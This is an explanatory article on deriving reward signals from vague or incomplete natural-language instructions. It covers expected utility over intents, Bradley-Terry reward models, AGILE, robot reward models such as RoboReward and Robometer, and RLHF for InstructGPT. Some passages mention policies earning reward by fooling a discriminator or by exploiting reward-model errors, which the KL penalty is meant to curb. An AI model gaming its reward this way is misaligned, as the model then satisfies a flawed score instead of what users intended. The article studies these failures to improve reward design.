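# Learning reward signals from ambiguous, varying or underspecified natural-language instructions

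## What an instruction leaves open, and what a reward has to settle

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine, usually called the agent, acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated world or a language model. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A person who tells a robot to tidy the kitchen, or asks a language model for a shorter draft, supplies only a sentence, but training still needs a number. Research on learning rewards from language studies how to turn the sentence into a reward when it has several meanings, changes from one task to the next, or omits things that matter.

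### States, actions, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce the basic terms. The *state* is the agent's situation, here the temperature of the room. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as switching the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, for example "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The *reward function* scores the result, and in this example it gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more points, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

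The goal of training is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function alone defines the task. Even the thermostat's reward function includes decisions that the instruction "keep the room at 70" does not. It gives full reward at 68 degrees, none at 67, and no penalty for wearing out the heater by switching it every minute.

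The same parts are simpler for a language model. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode (a single run at a task) usually ends after one score for that response. The score typically comes from a *reward model*, a reward function that developers train on data instead of programming by hand. Lambert notes that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. When the reward is learned from people, developers can also shape it, and they can get it wrong.

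### Four ways for an instruction to fall short

An *ambiguous* instruction has two or more distinct readings. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that moves coloured blocks around a grid. One of its instructions amounts to "put a red circle above a blue square", which leaves unclear whether a circle in the top-right corner is above a square in the bottom-left. The researchers decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only the cell immediately above would count. They had to choose a reading because a reward function must return a number for that arrangement.

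An *underspecified* instruction leaves out details that affect whether the user is satisfied. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking an image generator for a family having breakfast, without specifying the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is meant to advertise furniture, the table probably matters more. Other omissions are harmless. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" doesn't specify the L's position or orientation, or whether there can be stray blue blocks on the grid, and Bahdanau and colleagues accept all of these variations as correct. A good reward has to score the various L's the same but the various breakfasts differently, and the grammar of the two requests doesn't show which omissions matter.

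Papers differ in how they use "underspecified". Bahdanau and colleagues apply it to the L instruction too, while *LHAW* (2026), a study of long computer tasks, reserves it for requests that nobody could carry out without the missing information. Underspecification is still worth distinguishing from ambiguity, because the two differ in how easily an agent can notice them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, whereas a missing detail leaves no such trace. With coding models, sampling several answers and checking whether they differ often fails to reveal missing details. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), all ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved the same way in between 50.3% and 73.0% of underspecified tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, depending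 on the model and the version of the test. The programs agreed because the model had one default reading of an unclear instruction.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, context or constraints became either ambiguous or absent. For example, a request for an exact line count became a request for "a suitable summary" in the ambiguous version, while the version with missing information named the file but didn't say what to produce. Across twenty pairings of a model with the software that runs it, missing information also lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. The comparison is a little harsh, because agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply. When the constraints were unclear, agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points but their compliance with the intended constraints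 fell by 73.0 points, so a reward based only on completion would have barely changed.

Even clear instructions can *vary* between episodes. One episode might call for the red circle above the blue square, and the next for the circle to the right of the square. The same arrangement of blocks should then receive a reward of 1 in one episode and 0 in the other, so no function of the arrangement alone can be right in both. The reward has to take the instruction as an input, R(instruction, state) instead of R(state). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) calls tasks language-conditional when the instruction is part of the problem, and language-assisted when a text such as a game manual helps an agent that already has a reward. The spatial part of the block world has 990 possible instructions, all from a small formal grammar,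 so a programmer can write a reward that interprets every one. For ordinary English, Bahdanau and colleagues observe, the programmer would first have to solve fundamental problems of language understanding. They propose an *instruction-conditional reward model* instead, a single learned model that scores behaviour under many instructions, including some absent from its training examples.

The remaining problem is an incomplete instruction whose author does not know all the requirements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who tells a coding agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a literal retry charges customers twice. The owner left this requirement out because she did not know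 about it. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the requirements a user states, those the task actually imposes, and those the agent infers. In 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, they found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have worked out 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

Some unknown requirements, unlike the double charge, don't exist at the outset, either in the user's head or in any record an agent could search. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) deals with users whose wishes take shape during the conversation, so that a request for "a poem" that "includes an animal" becomes a request for a haiku with a tabby cat in it.

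### Intent, prompt and utility

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, offer a formal picture that accommodates most of this. Let i be the *intent*, meaning what the user wants, and let x be the prompt she types. Let y be an outcome, such as a response from a language model. The utility u(i, y) is a number that expresses how good y is for someone with intent i. The prompt is only a partial description of the intent, and people with different intents may type the same words. If one knows how common each intent is, and how likely its holders are to choose these words, Bayes' rule gives p(i | x), the probability of each intent given the prompt. The value of an outcome for a given prompt is then an average over intents:

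u(x, y) = Σᵢ p(i | x) · u(i, y)

This is the expected utility of y given x, a natural target for a reward model that is given only the prompt. Added context, such as a stated criterion or a profile of the user, narrows p(i | x). Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that splits a reward model's error into error about the context and error about the outcome given the context.

In these terms, a prompt is ambiguous when p(i | x) has a few separate peaks, and underspecified when p(i | x) spreads over many combinations of details to which u assigns different values. Varying instructions are changes in x. Incomplete instructions are harder to describe this way. The shop owner's utility depends on whether customers pay once or twice, but she hasn't thought about that when she types the prompt. To cover her case, one has to define u by how the outcome turns out for her rather than by what she would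 say if asked. A user whose wishes are still forming is harder still to describe, because there is not yet a fixed i to assign a probability to.

An invented example shows the effect of averaging. A user types "make this report shorter". She means "cut it to one page" with probability 0.6 and "trim the padding" with probability 0.4. The middle columns contain made-up utilities.

| Outcome | User wants one page (0.6) | User wants the padding trimmed (0.4) | Expected utility |
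|---|---|---|---|
| One-page version | 10 | −5 | 4.0 |
| Trimmed version | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The one-page version has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, and the trimmed version has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. An agent that acts on the likelier reading therefore does worse on average than one that acts on the less likely reading, because a one-page version badly fails the user who wanted her content kept, while a trimmed version only disappoints the user who wanted one page.

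Raising the probability of the one-page reading from 0.60 to 0.62 reverses the order of the two versions, so a small error in p(i | x) can change which one the agent should produce. The one-page version leaves four users in ten worse off than if the agent had done nothing (taking zero as the value of no change), and the trimmed version gives the other six a 2 when they could have had a 10. The trimmed version's 4.4 is an average that no individual user receives, and it is the highest average one response can achieve without further information. Asking users which version they meant would raise the average by up to 4.8 points.

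### Utilities from comparisons and from behaviour

The table simply assumed its utilities. People seldom produce such numbers on request, but they can usually say which of two responses they prefer, and the *Bradley-Terry model* links the two. It gives the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit a reward model, Lambert explains, developers collect pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, then adjust the model to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. The formula is a modelling choice; Sun (2024), in *Rethinking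 Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, which other methods can also achieve. In the picture of Pitis and colleagues the formula holds for one intent at a time, with u(i, y) as the score, and mixing intents upsets it. Suppose annotators read "make this report shorter" in the same 60–40 proportions as the users. Those who have one page in mind will nearly always pick the one-page version, the others nearly never, and the pooled comparisons will favour it by about 60 to 40. A single reward model fitted to them ranks the one-page version first, although expected utility ranked it second. The comparisons recorded who preferred what and lost how much they minded.

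*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed good behaviour, instead of starting with a reward function as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Ng and Russell (2000) addressed this problem early on in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A programmer might reward every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of another car, but this leaves out keeping a safe distance, and each such omission calls for more tuning by hand. Recordings of real drivers show the full compromise they make between speed and safety. However, many reward functions explain the same recordings, including one that gives zero everywhere, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Language can help to choose among them. *Masked IRL*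 (2025) pairs demonstrations with instructions, and a language model works out from each pair which features of the situation the reward should ignore.

### Five views of where the reward should come from

One view is that the reward should come from examples of success. Bahdanau and colleagues, for instance, train a model to tell finished arrangements of blocks from unfinished ones. Another view relies on people's judgments of behaviour, typically comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model can turn into scores. Others would translate the instruction into program code, as *ROSETTA* does with people's free-form preferences, or into a checklist. Either form makes the reward easy to read and correct, but the reward can be precise and still specify the wrong goal, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns of reward programs. In *Inferring Rewards from Language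 in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) treat the reward as a hidden quantity to be inferred from the user's words, so a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight" reveals something about what to book next time. The last view is that the agent should ask the user for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a language model to do this by rewarding each question according to how much the answer raises the probability of the right result.

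## Learning to recognise success from examples

People can often show what a finished task looks like even when they could not write a program to test for it. For example, almost anyone can pick out photographs of tidy kitchens. A model trained on enough such examples, each paired with its instruction, could predict whether a new kitchen is tidy, and its prediction could serve as the reward. These examples are easier for people to provide than full demonstrations, because a picture of the result need not show how the task was done or involve a body like the robot's.

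The approach also assumes that what counts as completing a task varies less between environments than how to complete it. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *From Language to Goals* with the command "go to the fruit bowl". The reward only has to detect a fruit bowl in front of the agent, so the same detector works in every house, while a policy needs a different route through each one. An agent with the reward can practise in an unfamiliar house until it finds the bowl, whereas an agent with only a policy depends on what it learned in other houses also working in the new one.

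Earlier work used a formal language to connect English commands to rewards, as in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan et al., 2015) and *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams et al., 2018). Fu and colleagues note that MacGlashan's version needed extensive design by hand. A designer had to anticipate the objects and relations that commands would mention, and a command about anything else could not be mapped to a reward. Later methods dropped the formal language and learned the reward from what the agent sees.

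### AGILE: a reward model and a policy trained together

Bahdanau and colleagues' method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains two neural networks at the same time, a policy and a reward model. The policy controls an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid, picking up and dropping coloured blocks. The reward model, or *discriminator*, takes an instruction c and an image s of the grid, and outputs D(c, s), the probability that s shows c completed.

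The discriminator needs examples of both finished and unfinished work. Finished work comes from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with correct arrangements. Unfinished work comes from the agent itself: AGILE stores the states the agent passes through, together with the instruction it was following, and labels all of them as failures. The discriminator then minimises

L = E_attempts[ −log(1 − D(c, s)) ] + E_examples[ −log D(c, s) ]

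where E is an average over the agent's attempts or over the dataset's examples. A score of 0.9 costs only 0.11 if the state came from the dataset, but 2.30 if it came from an attempt. At every step the policy receives a thresholded reward:

r = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, otherwise 0

Early in training, the discriminator wrongly accepts many states. As the agent finds these states, they are added to the store of failures, and the discriminator becomes stricter. AGILE takes this approach from generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), in which a network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. AGILE's discriminator receives only states, not actions, so it evaluates the result rather than how the agent reached it. It also takes the instruction as input, so one agent can learn many tasks.

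This training stops working once the agent becomes competent, because the agent fills the store with correct arrangements and AGILE labels these as failures too. Each training batch contains equal numbers of examples and attempts, and the discriminator that minimises the loss gives a state the probability e / (e + a), where e is how often the state occurs among the examples and a is how often it occurs among the attempts. For a correct arrangement that the agent has never built, a is zero and the score is 1. Once the agent builds it as often as it appears in the dataset, the score is 0.5, which no longer clears the threshold. If the agent builds it twice as often, the score drops to 0.33. The agent then earns no reward for correct arrangements, and its policy gets worse.

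Bahdanau and colleagues fix this by ranking the stored attempts by the discriminator's score D and discarding the highest, assuming that many of these are really successes, so that only the rest serve as failures. The best setting kept only the lowest-scoring 25%. When they kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Because the ranking uses the discriminator's own scores, a wrong arrangement that it scores highly is also discarded, and the error goes uncorrected. Discarding too many attempts removes the most informative failures, and Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning the share kept for each task. Tuning requires an independent measure of success, which in the block world was a programmed test.

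### How well AGILE works

The programmed test also allowed a direct comparison between AGILE and agents trained on the programmed reward, using instructions about spatial relations, such as the red circle above the blue square. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9%, but it needed an extra training exercise in which it predicted upcoming rewards. Without that exercise, such an agent learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's early mistakes helped AGILE. The discriminator's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, so the agent received some reward for near misses before the discriminator became stricter, whereas the programmed reward always required a perfect arrangement.

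When the researchers withheld 10% of the 990 instructions from training, AGILE performed as well on those as on the ones it had trained on. This is good evidence that the reward model learned how the parts of an instruction combine, though its design made that easier, because the network for each instruction had one module per word, connected according to the grammar. A simpler network that read the instruction as a string of symbols reached 97.5% on the full set.

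AGILE also needed many examples. It reached about 60% success with 8,000 and needed around 130,000 for its best performance, in a world of only 25 cells. Collecting that many photographs of tidy kitchens to train one robot would be impractical. Learning from examples is therefore practical only if designers can find them in existing data or start from a model that has already learned a good deal about the world.

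To test transfer, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. Nearly all the instructions could still be carried out, for example by moving the other block. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the altered world, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward model was still useful after the change, but the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost.

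The experiment closest to the motivating problem used vaguer instructions, which named shapes such as a circle, a snake or simply "connected". About 390 million arrangements satisfied at least one of the 36 instructions. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function and instead generated 100,000 correct arrangements as examples. They trained AGILE ten times and kept the policy and discriminator from the run whose policy earned the most reward from its own discriminator. Since a policy can also earn that reward by fooling the discriminator, they checked the final grids of 200 episodes by eye and found the right shape in 58% of them.

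Success rates varied widely around that average. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% of the time with eight, four of them in a colour it was not supposed to use. The researchers report that the agent usually started on the right shape and then got stuck among the extra blocks. If so, the failures came more from the policy than from the reward model, which fits the idea that recognising a result is easier than producing it. However, this is only an impression from watching episodes, because the researchers had no programmed test to measure the discriminator's accuracy on these shapes.

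### Whether rewards transfer better than policies

Fu and colleagues tested the transfer claim in simulated houses. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning, applies inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations of whole tasks, each paired with a command. The demonstrator takes a path τ under command c with probability

p(τ | c) ∝ exp( r(τ, c) )

so a path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. Training compares how often the demonstrations visit each situation with how often the best policy under the current reward would visit it. It raises the reward where demonstrators go more often than that policy, lowers it where they go less often, and settles when the two match.

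Every such update requires the best policy for the current reward, which is slow and unreliable to find by trial and error. Fu and colleagues therefore trained only in houses for which they had a full map, where they could compute the policy exactly. The trained reward function doesn't need a map. It takes the command and a panoramic view with every object already labelled, and returns a number.

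The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with ten demonstrations per task. Half the tasks were "go to X" and half were "move X to Y". For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy to copy the optimal actions directly. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying optimal actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
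| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Learned reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward, trial and error with guidance | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Reward trained on true values, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward trained on true values, trial and error with guidance | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

In new houses, the learned reward led to success about four times as often as the copied policy, 36.4% against 8.5%. This is the main evidence for the claim, but the comparison favours the reward, because a planner with a complete map used it while the copied policy had to act unaided. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm replaced the planner and had to learn by trial and error, success fell to 8.0%, about the same as copying. Most of AGILE's deficit seems to have a similar cause, since a related adversarial method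 reached 28.3% in new houses once it had an exact planner during training.

Difficulty with exploration explains part of the drop, because an agent moving at random almost never completes one of these tasks. The "guidance" in the table is an additional reward for getting closer to the goal, computed from the true solution. With guidance, the success rate in new houses was 57.5% using a reward network trained directly on true reward values, but only 14.9% using the reward learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to noise. The learned reward has a high peak at the goal and small spurious peaks elsewhere. An agent that has never reached the goal follows these smaller peaks, whereas a planner with a map can find the highest one.

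So a model can recognise when a task is done in a new house, but the agent only benefits if it can practise there effectively. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy may be the better choice where time or safety rules out retraining. The learned reward was also flawed, often rewarding the agent on "move X to Y" tasks for carrying the object to the right place without putting it down.

### Rewarding progress on an incomplete description

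In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used instructions written by people, which were messier than commands generated from a template. They showed crowd workers three-second clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and asked them to write instructions for what the player was doing. The 6,870 descriptions they kept included "climbling down the ladder" and "ladder dwon and running this away". They then trained a network called LEARN to predict whether a description matched a sequence of actions.

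In this method the language does not define success. The agent still gets 1 point from the game for reaching a programmed goal, and LEARN adds a smaller reward along the way:

bonus = γ · φ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

Here φ is the probability that the actions so far match the instruction, minus the probability that they don't. If φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the bonus is 0.295. Because the bonus depends only on changes in φ, it leaves the best policy for the original goal unchanged, though a poor instruction can still slow the agent down.

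Over 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, against 903 without it. (The paper gives the gain as 60%, though these averages imply 69%.) Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one, whose descriptions used the word "jump". Players usually jump while moving left or right, but people say "jump" whether the player moves left, right or neither, so LEARN could not identify which of the three actions the word meant.

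In one task, two workers mentioned going left and then down a ladder, and their instructions sped up learning. A third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls", without mentioning the ladder. With that instruction, LEARN's predictions fell as the agent moved down more often, although the task required moving down, and the gain in speed was no longer significant. Goyal and colleagues could tolerate this error because the task also had a programmed goal. LEARN also doesn't use what is on the screen and counts only actions, so it cannot use an instruction that depends on where the ladder is.

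### Robot reward models and the shortage of failures

Newer work starts from *vision-language models*, which have already learned from huge collections of images and text and so don't need 130,000 examples to learn what "above" means. Developers give the model an instruction and a video of a robot, and train it to score how much of the task the robot completed. AGILE had difficulty with its unfinished examples, and these models have a related problem, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes learns little about when to give a low score.

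An easy way to get examples with lower scores is to label frames by how far into a recording they occur. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording in 24 datasets and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. They used these labels to train three reward models: one estimates progress, one detects completion, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. The labels are accurate only if a robot advances at a constant rate. As *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out, real progress is uneven, with long plateaus while a robot searches or aligns its gripper, and sudden jumps when it completes a step.

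The progress estimates were still inaccurate after training, which reflects how rough the labels are. Training raised the share of exactly correct estimates from 13.10% to 13.87% and cut the average error from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames cover the eleven labels evenly, as the training frames do, a model that always answered 0.5 would do better, with an average error of about 0.27. Yet Wu and colleagues report that all three reward models improved a simulated robot beyond what it had learned by imitation, and that the progress reward helped most, so a reward can be inaccurate on individual frames and still improve the policy.

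Successful recordings can also be turned into examples of failure. ReWiND, a 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues, plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and trains the model to give falling scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) changes the instruction instead of the video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is a complete failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the right object.

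Lee and colleagues automated this relabelling. One language model describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees. Another writes them out, and a final check rejects any whose score doesn't fit. The scores run from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers also cut successful videos short to create unfinished attempts, and added RoboArena, a set of human-scored real robot trials that includes natural failures. They trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,072 examples.

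The RoboRewardBench test has 2,831 examples whose labels a person checked. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the labels on the five-point scale. Among 22 models, the larger RoboReward model came first with an error of 0.665, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with 0.691 and the full GPT-5 with 0.811. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906, and the worst model scored 1.607. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so the ranking covers only that generation.

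GPT-5 mini may have finished ahead of the full GPT-5 partly because it helped to create and screen the artificial failures, and because the people who checked the labels could read its reasoning. On the RoboArena trials, which humans scored, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of a small open model with no reward training. The benefit of training on the artificial failures also appears mainly on test examples made in the same way. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without them, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797.

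Training a real robot gives more independent evidence. Lee and colleagues trained an initially weak policy with rewards from three sources, on two tasks that were not in the reward models' training data. Each percentage comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
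| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

The ten-point gap between RoboReward and the human judge on the drawer task is two attempts out of 20. The two models differ by eight attempts on the toy monkey task, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Adding comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt is hard to score. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to the holder and then drops it, its progress could be scored as 0.7 or 0. But it is easy to rank a successful attempt above the failed one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn from failures that have no score.

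Robometer's training loss is the sum of three parts:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The progress part trains the model to score the frames of expert demonstrations, again by elapsed time, and the success part trains it to recognise when the task is complete. For the preference part, the model is given two videos and one instruction and predicts which attempt is better. This required no new human judgments, because the existing data already determines the rankings. An expert's attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one played backwards. The comparisons are used only to shape the network during training. When Robometer later rewards a robot, it takes a single video and outputs the progress shown.

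Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They compared versions of the model by how well each ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, even without failed attempts in the data, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, and a version of ReWiND that the researchers retrained on their own data scored 0.01.

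This weakness is easy to miss when a reward model is tested only on successful attempts. In the same experiment, all three versions of Robometer gave recordings of successes scores that rose almost perfectly with time, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95. The version that had learned only progress looked as good as the others until it had to rank failures. A policy in training fails most of the time, so the reward most needs to be accurate on failures.

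Training a real robot arm with rewards from Robometer raised an existing policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Rewards from the smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Because the reward model also decided when an attempt was over, these mistakes reinforced the wrong behaviour and ended attempts early. The researchers did not test the larger RoboReward model on the robot, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with that model.

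### What the reward models still get wrong

A person would be unlikely to make the errors that Lee and colleagues examined by hand. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper dropped beside a drawer that stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks to an attempt that left a toy monkey hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it named the objects correctly but described a grasp and a pull that had not happened, apparently because such scenes usually include them. Scoring errors like these are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to repeat whatever is scored highly.

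Accuracy also varies between settings. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error overall, but on a set of table-setting and coffee-making tasks its error was 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. Robometer can flag failed attempts in scenes that were not in its training data, and on average it did so better than the alternatives Liang and colleagues tried. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.81 over seven tasks but was 0.58 for folding a towel.

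Some errors occur because the model sees too little of what happened. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* notes that a robot putting several objects in a box looks much the same while picking up the first as while picking up the second. A model that sees only the current image, or a short stretch of video, may give both moments the same score. Robometer compresses each video to eight frames during training, which makes a brief slip of the gripper easy to miss.

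### How vague the instructions are

Most of these instructions vary from episode to episode, and few are ambiguous. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their houses contain two beds, which makes "move the cup to the bed" ambiguous, but their agent can't ask which bed is meant. Lee and colleagues use an automatic check to reject examples whose instruction doesn't fit the video or whose outcome isn't clearly visible, and a person then removes test examples with doubtful labels. The resulting scores measure how well models judge short, clear commands such as "pull the drawer out", but are poor evidence of how well they judge requests like "tidy the kitchen".

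Somebody still has to decide what the clear commands mean. In RoboReward's scoring rules, "left" means left from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view. If an object ends up in the right place but the cloth that should have stayed under it has moved, the robot loses only one point, because keeping the cloth in place counts as a minor requirement. A user who cared about the cloth would disagree. Counting only the cell immediately above as "above" in the block world is the same kind of decision. AGILE's discriminator learned that narrow sense from its examples without anyone writing it down, which is a real advantage of learning from examples. But it also means that the person who chooses the examples decides how the instruction is interpreted.

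Examples from people who interpret an instruction differently create another problem. Suppose some users illustrate "make this report shorter" with one-page versions and others with versions that only remove padding. Both would enter AGILE's dataset as finished work, so the discriminator would learn to accept both. The policy would get the same reward for either and could settle on whichever was easier to produce. The reward would not reflect that a one-page version badly fails some of the users.

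Goal images and demonstrations can supply physical details that are hard to put into words, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out, but people typically have to prepare them by hand, and methods that use them can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint or scene layout. The survey also calls for tests of whether a model can detect that it lacks the information to judge progress, for instance because the goal is underspecified. The reward models described here have no way to report this. AGILE's reward is 0 or 1, and RoboReward's is a whole number from 1 to 5. Robometer produces a probability for each of ten levels of progress, which could indicate uncertainty, but it averages them into a single number before the robot receives its reward.

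## Learning reward from people's judgments of behaviour

A person may not be able to say in advance how close a cup should be to her chair, but once it is set down she can usually tell whether it is close enough. Her judgment settles a detail that the instruction left open, without anyone having to anticipate it. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) use the request "to set a cup down near you" to show that a reward must work for many wordings of a request and many ways of carrying it out, must not depend on the cup's colour, and must capture what counts as near.

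Judgments also help with the shortage of failures in learning from examples of success. People judge what the agent actually does, so the training data include its mistakes, labelled as mistakes. But judgments cover only behaviour the agent has already produced. Abramson and colleagues point out that the resulting reward model is useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's, so people have to keep judging as the policy changes.

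The case for learning from people's judgments is weaker when users already know what they want. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of tools for creating things with AI, finds that these tools often show candidates and ask for a reaction even when the user's intent is well formed. A user who wants a document to be exactly one page long can say so faster than she can sort through drafts.

### From comparisons to a policy

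The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It began with Atari games and simulated robotics, where Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their choices (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was trained to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to do what users asked. They called the result InstructGPT.

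The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it produced a single score instead of predicting the next word. It took the prompt and the response as input, and the researchers fitted it to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

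In the last step, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts and learned by reinforcement to maximise

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model after imitation. The second term, the *KL penalty*, subtracts more the further the policy moves from π₀. If β is 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π₀ loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. Without the penalty, the policy could come to produce responses that are very unlike the ones people ranked and that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

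The pipeline leaves labellers to interpret unclear prompts. Ouyang and colleagues told them to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The reward model therefore learned from labellers' guesses about intent, and the data left out the least clear prompts. The researchers acknowledge that a labeller's guess may differ from what the user meant. Labellers couldn't see the context in which a prompt was written, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeller, so the data rarely show where labellers would have read a prompt differently.

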